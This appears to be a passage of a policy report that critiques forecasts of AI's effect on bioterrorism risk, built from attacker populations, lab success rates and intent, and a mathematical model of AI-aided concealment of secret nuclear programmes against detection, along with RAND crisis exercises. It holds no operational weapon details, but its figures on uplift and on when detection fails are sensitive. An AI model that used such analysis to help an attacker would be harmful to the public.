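The scenario with AI assumes that two studies have found large effects. In one, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make influenza virus within three months. In the other, AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts judges satisfactory. The arrows in the table show what changes.

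| Step | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Could also overcome operational obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per 100 years | 0.59 → 1.2 | 0.16 → 3.4 | 0.03 → 1.0 |

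The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. Without the AI gains, it adds up to about 0.8 attacks a century. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic is about 0.15%. With AI, the total rises to about 5.6 attacks a century and the annual risk to 1.1%. Righetti's simulations, which draw each input from a range instead of using one value, put the risk with AI at 1.05%. The report rounds this to 1.0%.

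AI also changes the type of attacker. In the baseline, PhDs account for about three-quarters of expected attacks despite being a tiny share of the people considered. With AI, science graduates account for about 60%, so watching only a small number of specialists would miss most of the expected attacks.

### Where the numbers come from

The number of people is the best-supported input. Righetti started with US degree statistics, estimated how many working-age graduates could afford the equipment, and extrapolated worldwide using measures such as the US share of research spending.

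Laboratory success is much less certain. An earlier panel of 12 experts had estimated a 55–75% chance of success for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. The 2025 survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates, after allowing for people who would give up. To check how quickly people give up, Righetti compared terrorist plots with diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The working assumption is that about half quit each time the effort required doubles, so 32% of those who put in a month would last three months and 8% would last a year.

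Because of that assumption, the scenario with AI may overstate the risk. The model adds the trial's full 10 points to the success rate for science graduates, even though the baseline rate already accounts for people who quit. If only 32% of would-be attackers lasted the three months, the trial result would add about 3 points, and the annual risk would be roughly 0.7%. The risk could be higher than that if AI also persuaded people to keep going.

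The main evidence on operational success is a database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 45% succeeded, but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48 cases. Righetti also used plots against US presidents and high-value robberies as comparisons. Righetti's report gives inconsistent results for graduates, with 50% in the text and 26% or 33% in the tables. Using 50% for everyone without a PhD would raise the baseline only from 0.15% to 0.19%, because people with PhDs account for most of the baseline.

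Intent is the hardest step to estimate. Public records from 1993 to 2024 include perhaps two people with science degrees who might have tried to cause an epidemic if able, which Righetti converts to about 0.01 per million people a year. For comparison, the rate for publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents is around 0.1 per million. The survey's estimates for PhDs were far higher, from 1 to 100 per million, and Righetti gives them little weight.

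The model supports that decision. At 100 per million, about two capable PhDs would attack every year and cause an epidemic every two or three years, which clearly hasn't been happening. But the low end of the survey's range, 1 per million, is harder to dismiss, and it would raise the baseline from 0.15% to about 0.4%. The rate is also uncertain because public incidents may not reveal everyone who intends an attack. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it.

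The chance of an epidemic combines three judgements: 40% that a suitable design is already known, 50% that the attacker identifies it and 80% that it spreads. These multiply to 16%, which the report rounds to 20%. Righetti withheld the details for security reasons and relied heavily on private conversations, so readers can't check this step the way they can check the others.

Deaths are easier to estimate, because natural epidemics provide data. Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The model's median result is 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI gains and 14,000 with them. Multiplying the central values gives a higher figure, about 3,750 a year without the AI gains, because a few very large epidemics raise the average well above the median. The average is the better figure for comparing expected deaths with those from other dangers.

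In a further scenario, AI also helps design new viruses. The annual risk rises to only 1.3%, but the expected deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because each epidemic is assumed to be four times as deadly.

### Which input matters most

When a forecast is a simple product of its inputs, doubling any one input for everyone doubles the result, so the input with the widest uncertainty matters most. For science graduates, Righetti's 90% range spans a factor of 4 for the number of graduates, 40 for laboratory success and 100 for intent.

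Changes in laboratory success and intent also compound. Righetti started from 2,000 expected deaths a year and changed these two inputs only for science graduates. Raising laboratory success to 10% left the total below 10,000, and raising intent to 1 per million left it below 33,000. Raising both together pushed it above 100,000.

This interaction already affects the headline result. Righetti assumes that intent doubles among people without PhDs, because an attack becomes more tempting when it is more likely to work. No laboratory trial could test this assumption, and without it the estimated risk with AI would be about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. The planning study has no direct effect on the estimate. Righetti leaves operational success unchanged, reasoning that AI's help would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the extra people who reach that stage.

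Forecasters can't easily separate ability from intent using the historical record, because a lack of attacks shows only that the product of the two is small. Suppose that 1% of graduates could make a virus and 0.03 per million would try each year. The expected number of attacks would be the same if 10% could make one and 0.003 per million would try. Adding 10 percentage points to the success rate multiplies the risk by 11 in the first case but only doubles it in the second. Two forecasters who agree about today's risk could therefore disagree about how much AI will change it.

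For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who identified nine factors that make biological weapons rare. They thought the weapons were difficult to make and that near-term AI might change this less than people fear. If they are right about the difficulty, AI could raise the risk more in the long run, but it would first have to become much better at hands-on help than the 2025 models were.

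### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to read a draft and enter their own estimates. Some of the specialists had published differing views, including Kathleen Vogel, who has called AI-assisted development of biological weapons a distant possibility. Reviewers were advised to spend about five hours on the task.

| | Without AI gains, per year | With AI gains, per year |
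|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Six specialists, median | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The brackets show 90% ranges. The specialists expected AI to make fewer people capable than Righetti did (350,000 versus 981,000), which helps explain their lower result. The group medians are close to Righetti's, but some reviewers gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap.

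The agreement between the survey, the model and the review is also weak evidence because the three are not fully independent. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which probably moved their answers closer to Righetti's. The superforecasters had all taken part in the 2025 survey, which also supplied some of the model's inputs.

The survey's 0.3% covers epidemics caused by anyone, while Righetti's 0.15% covers only those caused by lone attackers but includes smaller epidemics. Because the estimates cover different sets of epidemics, one can't be subtracted from the other, and they don't show that lone attackers cause half the risk.

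### From one year to ten

Compounding each annual figure as if it stayed constant gives these ten-year risks:

| Estimate | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, no condition | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Survey, AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Survey, AI enables half of non-experts, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Righetti, without AI gains | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Righetti, with AI gains | 1.0% | 9.6% |
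| Righetti's reviewers, with AI gains | 0.6% | 5.8% |

The uncertainty also grows over a decade, as Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13% a year with AI becomes 1.5% to 75%. Quoting only the 9.6% would give a false sense of precision.

The survey asked only about 2028, and Righetti estimated the annual risk after AI crossed two thresholds, without saying when that would happen. None of these studies forecast a constant annual risk over ten years. The next table uses the survey's rates, and an invented rate of 3% for still more capable AI, to show how much the total risk from January 2027 to December 2036 depends on how the annual rate changes during that period.

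| Path | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| 1.5% throughout | 14.0% |
| 0.3% for three years, then 1.5% for seven | 10.8% |
| 1.5% for three years, then 0.4% for seven as safeguards take effect | 7.1% |
| 1.5% for five years, then 3% for five as AI improves further | 20.4% |

The most doubtful part of the constant-rate assumption is that AI stays at the level named in the condition. A model that matches today's virologists will have much better successors within ten years, which may help with steps the earlier model could not.

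Defences will also change. DNA screening lowers the chance that an attacker gets materials, while better disease surveillance and faster vaccines mostly reduce deaths, which could keep an outbreak below the death threshold that forecasters were asked about. Intent to attack may come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. A widely reported biological attack could inspire others even if it killed few people.

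The 14% and 9.6% figures are therefore best read as ten-year probabilities if the risk in one bad year applied in all ten. A proper ten-year forecast would need a rate for each year and the chance that AI and the safeguards had reached each level by then.

### An earlier tournament

Longer-range forecasts of biological risk date from before ChatGPT. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, shared their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Williams reports the biological results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

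| Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Biological-risk experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Biological weapons attacks killing over 1,000 people each by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Non-state attacks killing over 100,000 people each by 2050 | 0.038 | 0 |
| State attacks killing over 100,000 people each by 2050 | 0.15 | 0 |
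| Countries thought to have biological weapons programmes in 2050 | 7 | 10.5 |

The first two rows are probabilities, and the rest are expected numbers. The superforecasters' figure of 0.038 for groups and individuals averages 0.14% a year over about 28 years, close to Righetti's baseline of 0.15% for a somewhat different event. The superforecasters' figure for states is four times as high. Righetti's model leaves out states, as does most research on how AI helps novices, so both may omit a large share of the danger.

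The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero biological weapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The later date explains some of the gap, and the median can be zero even if a minority expect such attacks. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for specific causes, or that the experts had other causes in mind.

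Only 14 of the participants were specialists in biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and just seven completed the final survey on catastrophe and extinction. Participants also disagreed about whether to include failed attempts in the base rate, which would raise it above zero. Most counted only successful attacks on this scale, of which there have been none.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 policy analysis, nevertheless uses the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard". It grants that they may be wrong, but argues that they are the best anyone can feasibly produce and that critics should have to show why other forecasts are better.

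By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by then at 2.3%.

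Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving trends, on which simple rules do well, so these results don't show that such rules would predict a sudden rise in biological risk.

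Forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions settled so far had almost no correlation with their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. That record therefore gives no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.8%, or the reverse, and it weakens the case for treating either figure as authoritative.

### Can such small probabilities be useful?

Sceptics object that nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% a year, and the arithmetic supports them. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the true annual rate is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, favour the lower one by only 53 to 47. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 250 such years, and the rate would certainly change in that time.

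In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Anwar, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who says AI increases biological risk needs both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. They found that the existing studies were at an early stage. The novice trial has since tested one step, but no study has tested the whole sequence from a model's answer to an epidemic.

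Defenders of these forecasts reply that policy often depends on comparisons. If every expert overestimated the risk tenfold, the survey's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% would become 0.03% and 0.15%, but AI would still multiply the risk by five and the safeguards would still remove about 90% of the increase. A government choosing between two safeguards of equal cost could use the forecasts without knowing the true level of risk.

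The level of the forecasts also matters when the government decides whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, so 100,000 deaths correspond to $875 billion. Cutting the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would then be worth at least $7.4 billion a year. If the forecasts were ten times too high, it would be worth about $740 million. Safeguards costing $2 billion a year would therefore be well worth buying if the forecasts were right, but not if they were ten times too high.

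Comparing forecasts across scenarios can also mislead. A world in which AI matched top virologists by early 2026 would probably also have better AI for planning, hacking and laboratory automation. A forecaster who gives a higher risk for that world may be reacting to all of these abilities, so the difference between 0.3% and 1.5% may not be due to virology skill alone. Respondents shown a series of increasingly alarming scenarios may also feel they ought to give increasingly high answers.

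Forecasts of the intermediate steps can be checked within a few years, and two already have been. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. A risk estimate tied to a written test, such as the 1.5%, is therefore less credible than one tied to measured success in a laboratory. Righetti's model can also use the laboratory result directly.

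## A mathematical model of hidden nuclear programmes over ten years

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to make fissile material, and the plant that makes it may reveal the programme. In 2025, Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the race between technology that helps a state hide a weapons programme and technology that helps others find it. The model estimates how many secret attempts would go undetected over ten years. Their paper won a best-paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis, as Herzog (2025) reports in *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*.

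### Concealment, detection and the gap between them

The model has two main quantities. P(t) is a state's ability to evade detection in year *t*, including any help from AI, simulation software and 3D printing. D(t) is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to find a secret programme. Both are index numbers without units. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 in 2025 (year 0) because they think detection is currently clearly ahead of evasion.

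P follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The ceiling of 120 represents physical limits that better software can't remove, such as how much material a plant can process. The growth rate *g* depends on AI, and the paper uses three values:

| Scenario | g, per year | Initial doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | 36 months | The spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery |
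| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | 25 months | The time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | 7 months | The rate at which some frontier AI capabilities were doubling |

D rises in steps, from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. Allison and Herzog give P and D curves of different shapes because companies improve AI continuously for profit, whereas governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

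The gap between the two, P(t) − D(t), starts at −30, which means that detectors are ahead. A positive gap would mean that hiders are ahead.

### From the gap to the chance of detection

The chance that others detect an attempt depends on the gap:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(κ × gap))

The 0.10 is a floor because Allison and Herzog assume that, however good concealment becomes, a defector, a leak or a lucky satellite pass still exposes one programme in ten. The constant κ (kappa) sets how sharply detection falls as hiders gain an advantage, and is normally 0.4. An earlier version of the formula in the paper has a sign reversed, which would make detection improve as hiders got better, but the version here is correct.

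| Gap | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| −30 (the starting point) | Over 99.9% |
| −10 | 98% |
| −5 | 89% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +5 | 21% |
| +10 | 12% |
| +30 | 10% |

Detection therefore goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible as the detectors' lead falls by about 20 points. Allison and Herzog chose 0.4 to match the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors aim to detect about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material. The formula gives 90% when detectors lead by about five points. At the starting lead of 30, they catch nearly everyone, a higher rate than the IAEA itself aims for today.

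### How often states try

Allison and Herzog assume a hazard rate of 5% a year for secret attempts across all countries combined, which works out on average to one attempt every 20 years, or half an attempt per decade.

One of the three reasons given for the 5% figure is that it fits the IAEA's 90% detection target, but a detection target isn't evidence of how often states start secret programmes. Another is that about ten advanced countries have full knowledge of how to produce nuclear fuel but no weapons. If each has a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, the chances add up to 5%, though the 0.5% is itself a guess.

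The best reason is the historical record. Between 1991 and 2024, other countries uncovered four secret programmes, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, a rate of about 12% a year. Without Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, the rate is about 6%.

Two cases are too few to estimate the rate of attempts precisely. If attempts follow a Poisson distribution, two in 34 years are compatible with any rate from about 0.7% to 21% a year. The record also includes only discovered programmes. All the model's results are proportional to this rate, so its uncertainty applies to them too.

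### Working through the slow case

The model's main result is R(10), the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. To get it, Allison and Herzog multiply the attempt rate λ (lambda) by the chance of escaping detection at each moment, and add up the results over the decade:

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ λ × (1 − chance of detection) dt

In the Limited AI scenario, the slowest of the three, this is easy to estimate by hand. Hiders draw level when P reaches 55, the value of D between years 3 and 7:

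120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

t = ln(4.23) / 0.23 ≈ 6.3 years

| Year | P | D | Gap | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 71% |
| 6.3 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 55% |
| 7, after the upgrade | 60 | 59 | +1 | 46% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

Before the crossing, detectors catch almost every attempt. Afterwards they soon catch only one in ten, so undetected attempts accumulate at 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045 a year. The crossing leaves 3.7 years of the decade:

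R(10) ≈ 0.045 × 3.7 ≈ 0.17

That matches the published figure. Integrating the formula exactly gives 0.16, because the upgrade in year 7 briefly restores some detection. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16%.

The same shortcut works for the faster scenarios, because the result depends almost entirely on the date when hiders overtake detectors. It also shows that R(10) can't exceed 0.45 while the attempt rate stays at 5%, even if hiders are ahead for the whole decade.

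### Results for all three growth rates

Allison and Herzog also model a "moonshot", a large early investment in detection. It raises D by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, bringing it to 82. It also raises κ to 0.6, because combining data from more sensors should separate real programmes from false alarms more sharply.

Another variation lets weak detection encourage extra attempts:

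λ = 0.05 × (1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (gap − 40))))

The chance of a new secret programme starting stays close to 5% a year when detectors are ahead. It rises to 12.5% when hiders lead by 40 points and approaches 20% if their lead keeps growing. The fourfold increase represents two or three countries that had held back but then start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog say they chose these values for plausibility because no precedent exists.

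The table gives R(10), with the chance of at least one undetected attempt in brackets.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Accelerated detection | Ordinary detection, extra attempts | Accelerated detection, extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

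The published figures for extra attempts with ordinary detection are 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44, which don't quite match the 0.19, 0.42 and 1.34 (approximately) obtained by integrating the printed formula. Making the response to the gap about twice as steep as printed gives results close to the published figures, so the simulations may have used a different value. The scenarios stay in the same order either way.

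Extra attempts raise R(10) far more than faster AI does alone. With ordinary detection and a fixed attempt rate, moving from the slowest AI scenario to the fastest raises R(10) by 0.23. Letting the attempt rate rise in response to AI in the fastest scenario adds another 1.04. The paper's most alarming number therefore depends mainly on a judgement about how governments would behave.

### Why better detection fails against the fastest AI

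With Transformative AI and ordinary detection, hiders overtake detectors after about 13 months. If detection upgrades are accelerated, the first arrives at month 12 but delays the crossing only until month 17. P reaches 105 by year 3, so hiders are already far ahead when the second upgrade raises D to 72. P is almost 120 when the third raises D to 82.

At those distances, detection stays at its 10% floor before and after each upgrade. The investment therefore gains about four months, which reduces R(10) only from 0.40 to 0.39. Detectors would have to improve by at least 70 points to match hiders at the ceiling, and the whole accelerated programme improves them by only 32.

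If weak detection encourages extra attempts, accelerated detection cuts R(10) from 1.44 to 0.90, but this benefit is doubtful. It arises because accelerated detection reduces the hiders' final lead from 61 points to 38, and the formula assumes that a smaller lead tempts fewer states. The chance of getting caught is 10% in both cases, so a government that understood its real chances would have no reason to be more cautious at 38 points than at 61.

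The results also depend heavily on the ceiling. Allison and Herzog tried values from 100 to 140, all well above the 82 that accelerated detection can reach, so they tested no case in which detectors catch up. If the ceiling were 80, the third upgrade would put detectors back ahead in year 6, and R(10) with a fixed attempt rate would be about 0.22 instead of 0.39. Whether better detection fails depends on how much concealment is physically possible as well as on how fast AI improves.

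### Changing the starting values

Allison and Herzog write that their results are robust to other starting values as long as D begins above P, and that R(10) is stable if the initial gap changes by 20%. Their equations don't support this for slow AI. Suppose P starts at 10 instead of 20 and everything else stays the same:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 11e^(−0.23t))

In year 10, P is then 57 and D is 59, so hiders don't catch up until about year 10.3. R(10) falls from 0.17 to about 0.006. The next table repeats the calculation for two smaller changes, both within 20% of the original gap. Only the row that starts at 20 comes from the paper.

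| P in year 0 | Initial gap | Hiders overtake detectors | R(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | −24 | Year 4.9 | 0.23 |
| 20 | −30 | Year 6.3 | 0.17 |
| 14 | −36 | Year 8.7 | 0.06 |
| 10 | −40 | Year 10.3 | 0.006 |

Nobody has measured P, so there is no evidence for preferring 20 to 14 or 10. The fastest scenario is much less sensitive to this choice, since starting at 10 delays its crossing by only about eight months and lowers R(10) from 0.40 to 0.37.

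The ten-year limit also affects the results. With slow AI, accelerated detection appears to remove 98% of the risk, but the calculation stops just before hiders would overtake detectors in year 10.3. If nobody upgraded detection again, the expected number of undetected attempts by year 15 would be about 0.21, compared with 0.39 under ordinary detection. The investment would still be worthwhile, but it would reduce the risk by roughly half rather than 98%.

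The detectors' lead in 2025 is disputed. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s machine for enriching uranium, without foreign help, and that secret centrifuge programmes are extremely hard to detect. If hiders were already well ahead, R(10) would be close to its maximum of 0.45 however fast AI improved. AI could then make matters worse mainly by encouraging more states to try.

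Another simplification probably makes the results too high. The formula assumes that detectors have one chance to catch each attempt, but a weapons programme usually runs for years. If detectors had an independent 10% chance in each of five years, 59% of programmes would escape detection instead of 90%, and R(10) in the fastest scenario would fall from 0.40 to about 0.26.

Allison and Herzog also overstate the effect of raising the detection floor from 10% to 15%. They write that this would halve R(10) in the fastest scenarios, but by their formula the share of attempts that escape detection would fall from 90% to 85%, which lowers R(10) by only about 6%.

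Allison and Herzog anticipate the general complaint that their inputs are invented. They call the model "a heuristic framework" for organising the analysis, not a tool for prediction, and acknowledge that it leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics. They have put an interactive version online so that sceptics can try other assumptions.

That is a fair answer to anyone who treats 16% as a forecast. It is less convincing for comparisons such as the 98% reduction, which depend on the same invented inputs. The most robust result is that an upgrade makes the most difference when the two sides are nearly level, and very little once hiders are far ahead.

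### Can AI benchmarks stand for concealment?

The three growth rates come from general trends in technology, and none measures how well anyone can hide a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog argue that general AI progress is still relevant because companies have a commercial reason to make models good at all of science and engineering. A model built for drug discovery or spreadsheets may therefore also acquire knowledge useful for weapons. It could replace some of the specialists a programme needs and, combined with 3D printing, reduce the purchases that alert export-control officials.

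The seven-month doubling in the fastest scenario matches the historical growth of AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives that doubling time for 2019–2025, but only 131 days since 2023. If P doubled every 131 days at first, hiders would overtake detectors after about eight months and R(10) would be 0.42, barely above 0.40 because the result is already near its maximum.

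The bigger problem is that the benchmark's tasks, which are mostly software-based, have clear instructions and automatic scoring, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and found that models do worse on messier tasks. Hiding a nuclear programme is very messy because the organisers have to keep suppliers and staff quiet, explain unusual purchases and disguise a building from satellites.

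If concealment doubles only once for every five doublings on AI benchmarks, a benchmark doubling time of seven months would give P a doubling time of 35 months, almost exactly that of the Limited AI scenario. The same AI progress could therefore produce either 0.17 or 0.40, depending on how well benchmark progress translates into concealment, which no study has measured.

A hidden nuclear programme still needs fissile material, and better advice from a chatbot would not reduce the heat that a centrifuge plant gives off. Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. That kind of heat probably helped analysts find North Korea's secret enrichment site at Kangson.

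However, the physical signs of enrichment can change. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical improvements have already made enrichment less energy-intensive and easier to hide. A weapons programme also needs far less enrichment than a nuclear power station, so its plant can be much smaller. Several of the 32 experts interviewed for the paper worried that AI could help someone find less visible methods, though they also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons programme.

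In the model, the need for material appears only in the ceiling on P. If enrichment remains hard to hide whatever AI can do, the ceiling might be well below 120, and detectors could stay ahead even with very fast AI. If AI helps discover a much less visible process, 120 could be about right. Benchmark data can't show which ceiling is correct. METR sees no sign yet that growth in time horizons is slowing, and warns that when only the early part of an S-curve is available, small differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of its ceiling.

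### Whether states can use what they get

P rises as soon as AI improves, as though every state could immediately put the new technology to work. Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues that this is where earlier predictions of runaway proliferation went wrong. New technology spreads in four stages, and a state can fail at any of them:

| Stage | What happens | What can stop it |
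|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | A state gains access to the technology | Export controls, monitoring, sabotage, computer security |
| Adoption | It puts the technology into regular use | Missing tacit knowledge, a weak industrial base |
| Integration | It changes its existing programme to include the technology | Complexity, poor management, lack of motivation |
| Stabilisation | Other countries respond | Arms control, confidence-building measures, stronger norms |

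Montgomery tests this argument on the network run by A. Q. Khan. It sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so rapid proliferation would have been expected. The plans Khan had stolen from a European company were incomplete and described a design the company had already abandoned. Pakistan needed about six years to get a working version, compared with an average of two years for simpler home-grown programmes. Khan complained that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure and trained people to use what they bought.

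The sales also made the buyers easier to catch. The buyers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies could recognise suspicious orders. In 2003 the agencies intercepted a shipment to Libya that they had tracked from the factory. Montgomery concludes that the network slowed proliferation overall.

That conclusion does not hold for every buyer. North Korea eventually made its own version of one of Khan's designs, which probably enlarged its arsenal, although the network contributed little to its first test, which used plutonium. The case better supports the claims that stolen technology can take a decade or more to become useful and that its spread can leave evidence.

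MIT News' *3 Questions*, a 2014 interview with Kemp, partly supports Montgomery. Kemp thinks that the technical barrier to centrifuges had disappeared by the 1980s, but that running a research programme was still too hard for Libya and possibly for Iraq. Most countries that could build weapons stopped short because they valued their economic and political ties, or were satisfied with having the option. Better concealment would not necessarily change this, which is another reason to doubt that attempts would quadruple.

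Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's examples are mostly about hardware, whereas commercial AI is widespread and many states will already have people who can use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. AI may also supply some of the tacit knowledge that Khan's customers lacked.

The reply is strongest for adoption, because using a chatbot takes far less training than running a centrifuge. It is weaker for integration, because Ukraine's drone racers already had working drones and an urgent war, while a nuclear programme has to coordinate large facilities in secret for years. R(10) counts attempts that escape detection, whether or not they produce a weapon. If half of these attempts failed because of bad management or missing skills, the expected number of secret new arsenals would be half of R(10).

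Montgomery also expects detectors to react, and thinks AI and satellite imagery may at first help them more than they help hiders. The evidence for AI is mixed, since one pilot study that used machine learning to search news articles missed known proliferation risks. More broadly, Montgomery argues that each side's gains provoke a response from the other, which keeps the balance fairly steady. In the model, by contrast, D rises on fixed dates, whether or not hiders have just taken the lead.

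To model such a response, suppose governments add a further 10-point upgrade when hiders draw level. With slow AI and ordinary detection, this delays the lasting crossing until year 8.3 and cuts R(10) from 0.17 to about 0.08. With the fastest AI, the same upgrade delays the crossing by a little over three months and cuts R(10) by only about 0.01. Montgomery's balancing process could therefore work if concealment improves over years, as it did with centrifuges, but governments would have to respond much faster if AI shortened that to months.

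## Scenarios and planning when probabilities cannot be trusted

The nuclear model's ten-year chance of at least one undetected weapons attempt ranges from 0.3% to 76%, depending on how fast AI improves, how much governments invest in detection and how other states react. Governments have to set budgets long before anyone can narrow that range. They can instead look for plans that would work tolerably well at both ends of the range. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) recommends this switch from forecasting to decision support for national security in general. Popper thinks prediction fails when officials need it most, because they then have many options, a complex system to understand and evidence that experts interpret differently.

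Scenarios can help planners find weaknesses without relying on probabilities. A health ministry can work through a scenario in which an engineered virus spreads from an unknown source, checking week by week who would notice, who could give orders and what would run out. It might discover that its plan relies on tests that detect only known viruses. But the ministry can't learn from the scenario whether such an outbreak has a 0.1% or a 10% chance of happening, so it can't use the scenario to decide how much to spend on better tests.

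### Rehearsing an AI-made pandemic

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, people respond to an imagined crisis involving very advanced AI. Each scenario is both an acute crisis for the United States and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). A facilitator plays the president's National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another exercise in the series, run four times, in which the players formed a mock version of the top-level committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response.

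In the exercise most relevant to weapons, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic, and several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran it ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists, and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.

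Participants facing the same crisis recommended different policies depending on how they answered a few questions. One was whether AI is a "force multiplier", which makes existing biological threats worse, or a "game changer". Bajema and Zarka put a similar question to their experts, who mostly saw AI as an accelerator. The other questions were whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular attackers, when to escalate, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

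Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. That ranking is weaker evidence, because the story they were given involves an outbreak that earlier warning would obviously have helped to contain. Participants given a story about a plot that police nearly missed might have ranked intelligence work first. Shenk and colleagues also list intelligence, counterintelligence and proliferation monitoring among the capabilities needed, and they suggest playbooks, or responses prepared in advance.

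The number of participants also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. People in the same room influence one another, so the 119 participants in the ten exercises are closer to ten independent observations than to 119. RAND could learn more from the same number of exercises by telling half the groups that the virus came from an open-weight model and the other half that it came from a state laboratory, while keeping everything else the same. Any consistent difference in their recommendations would show how much the source matters to them.

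### Five futures from nine questions

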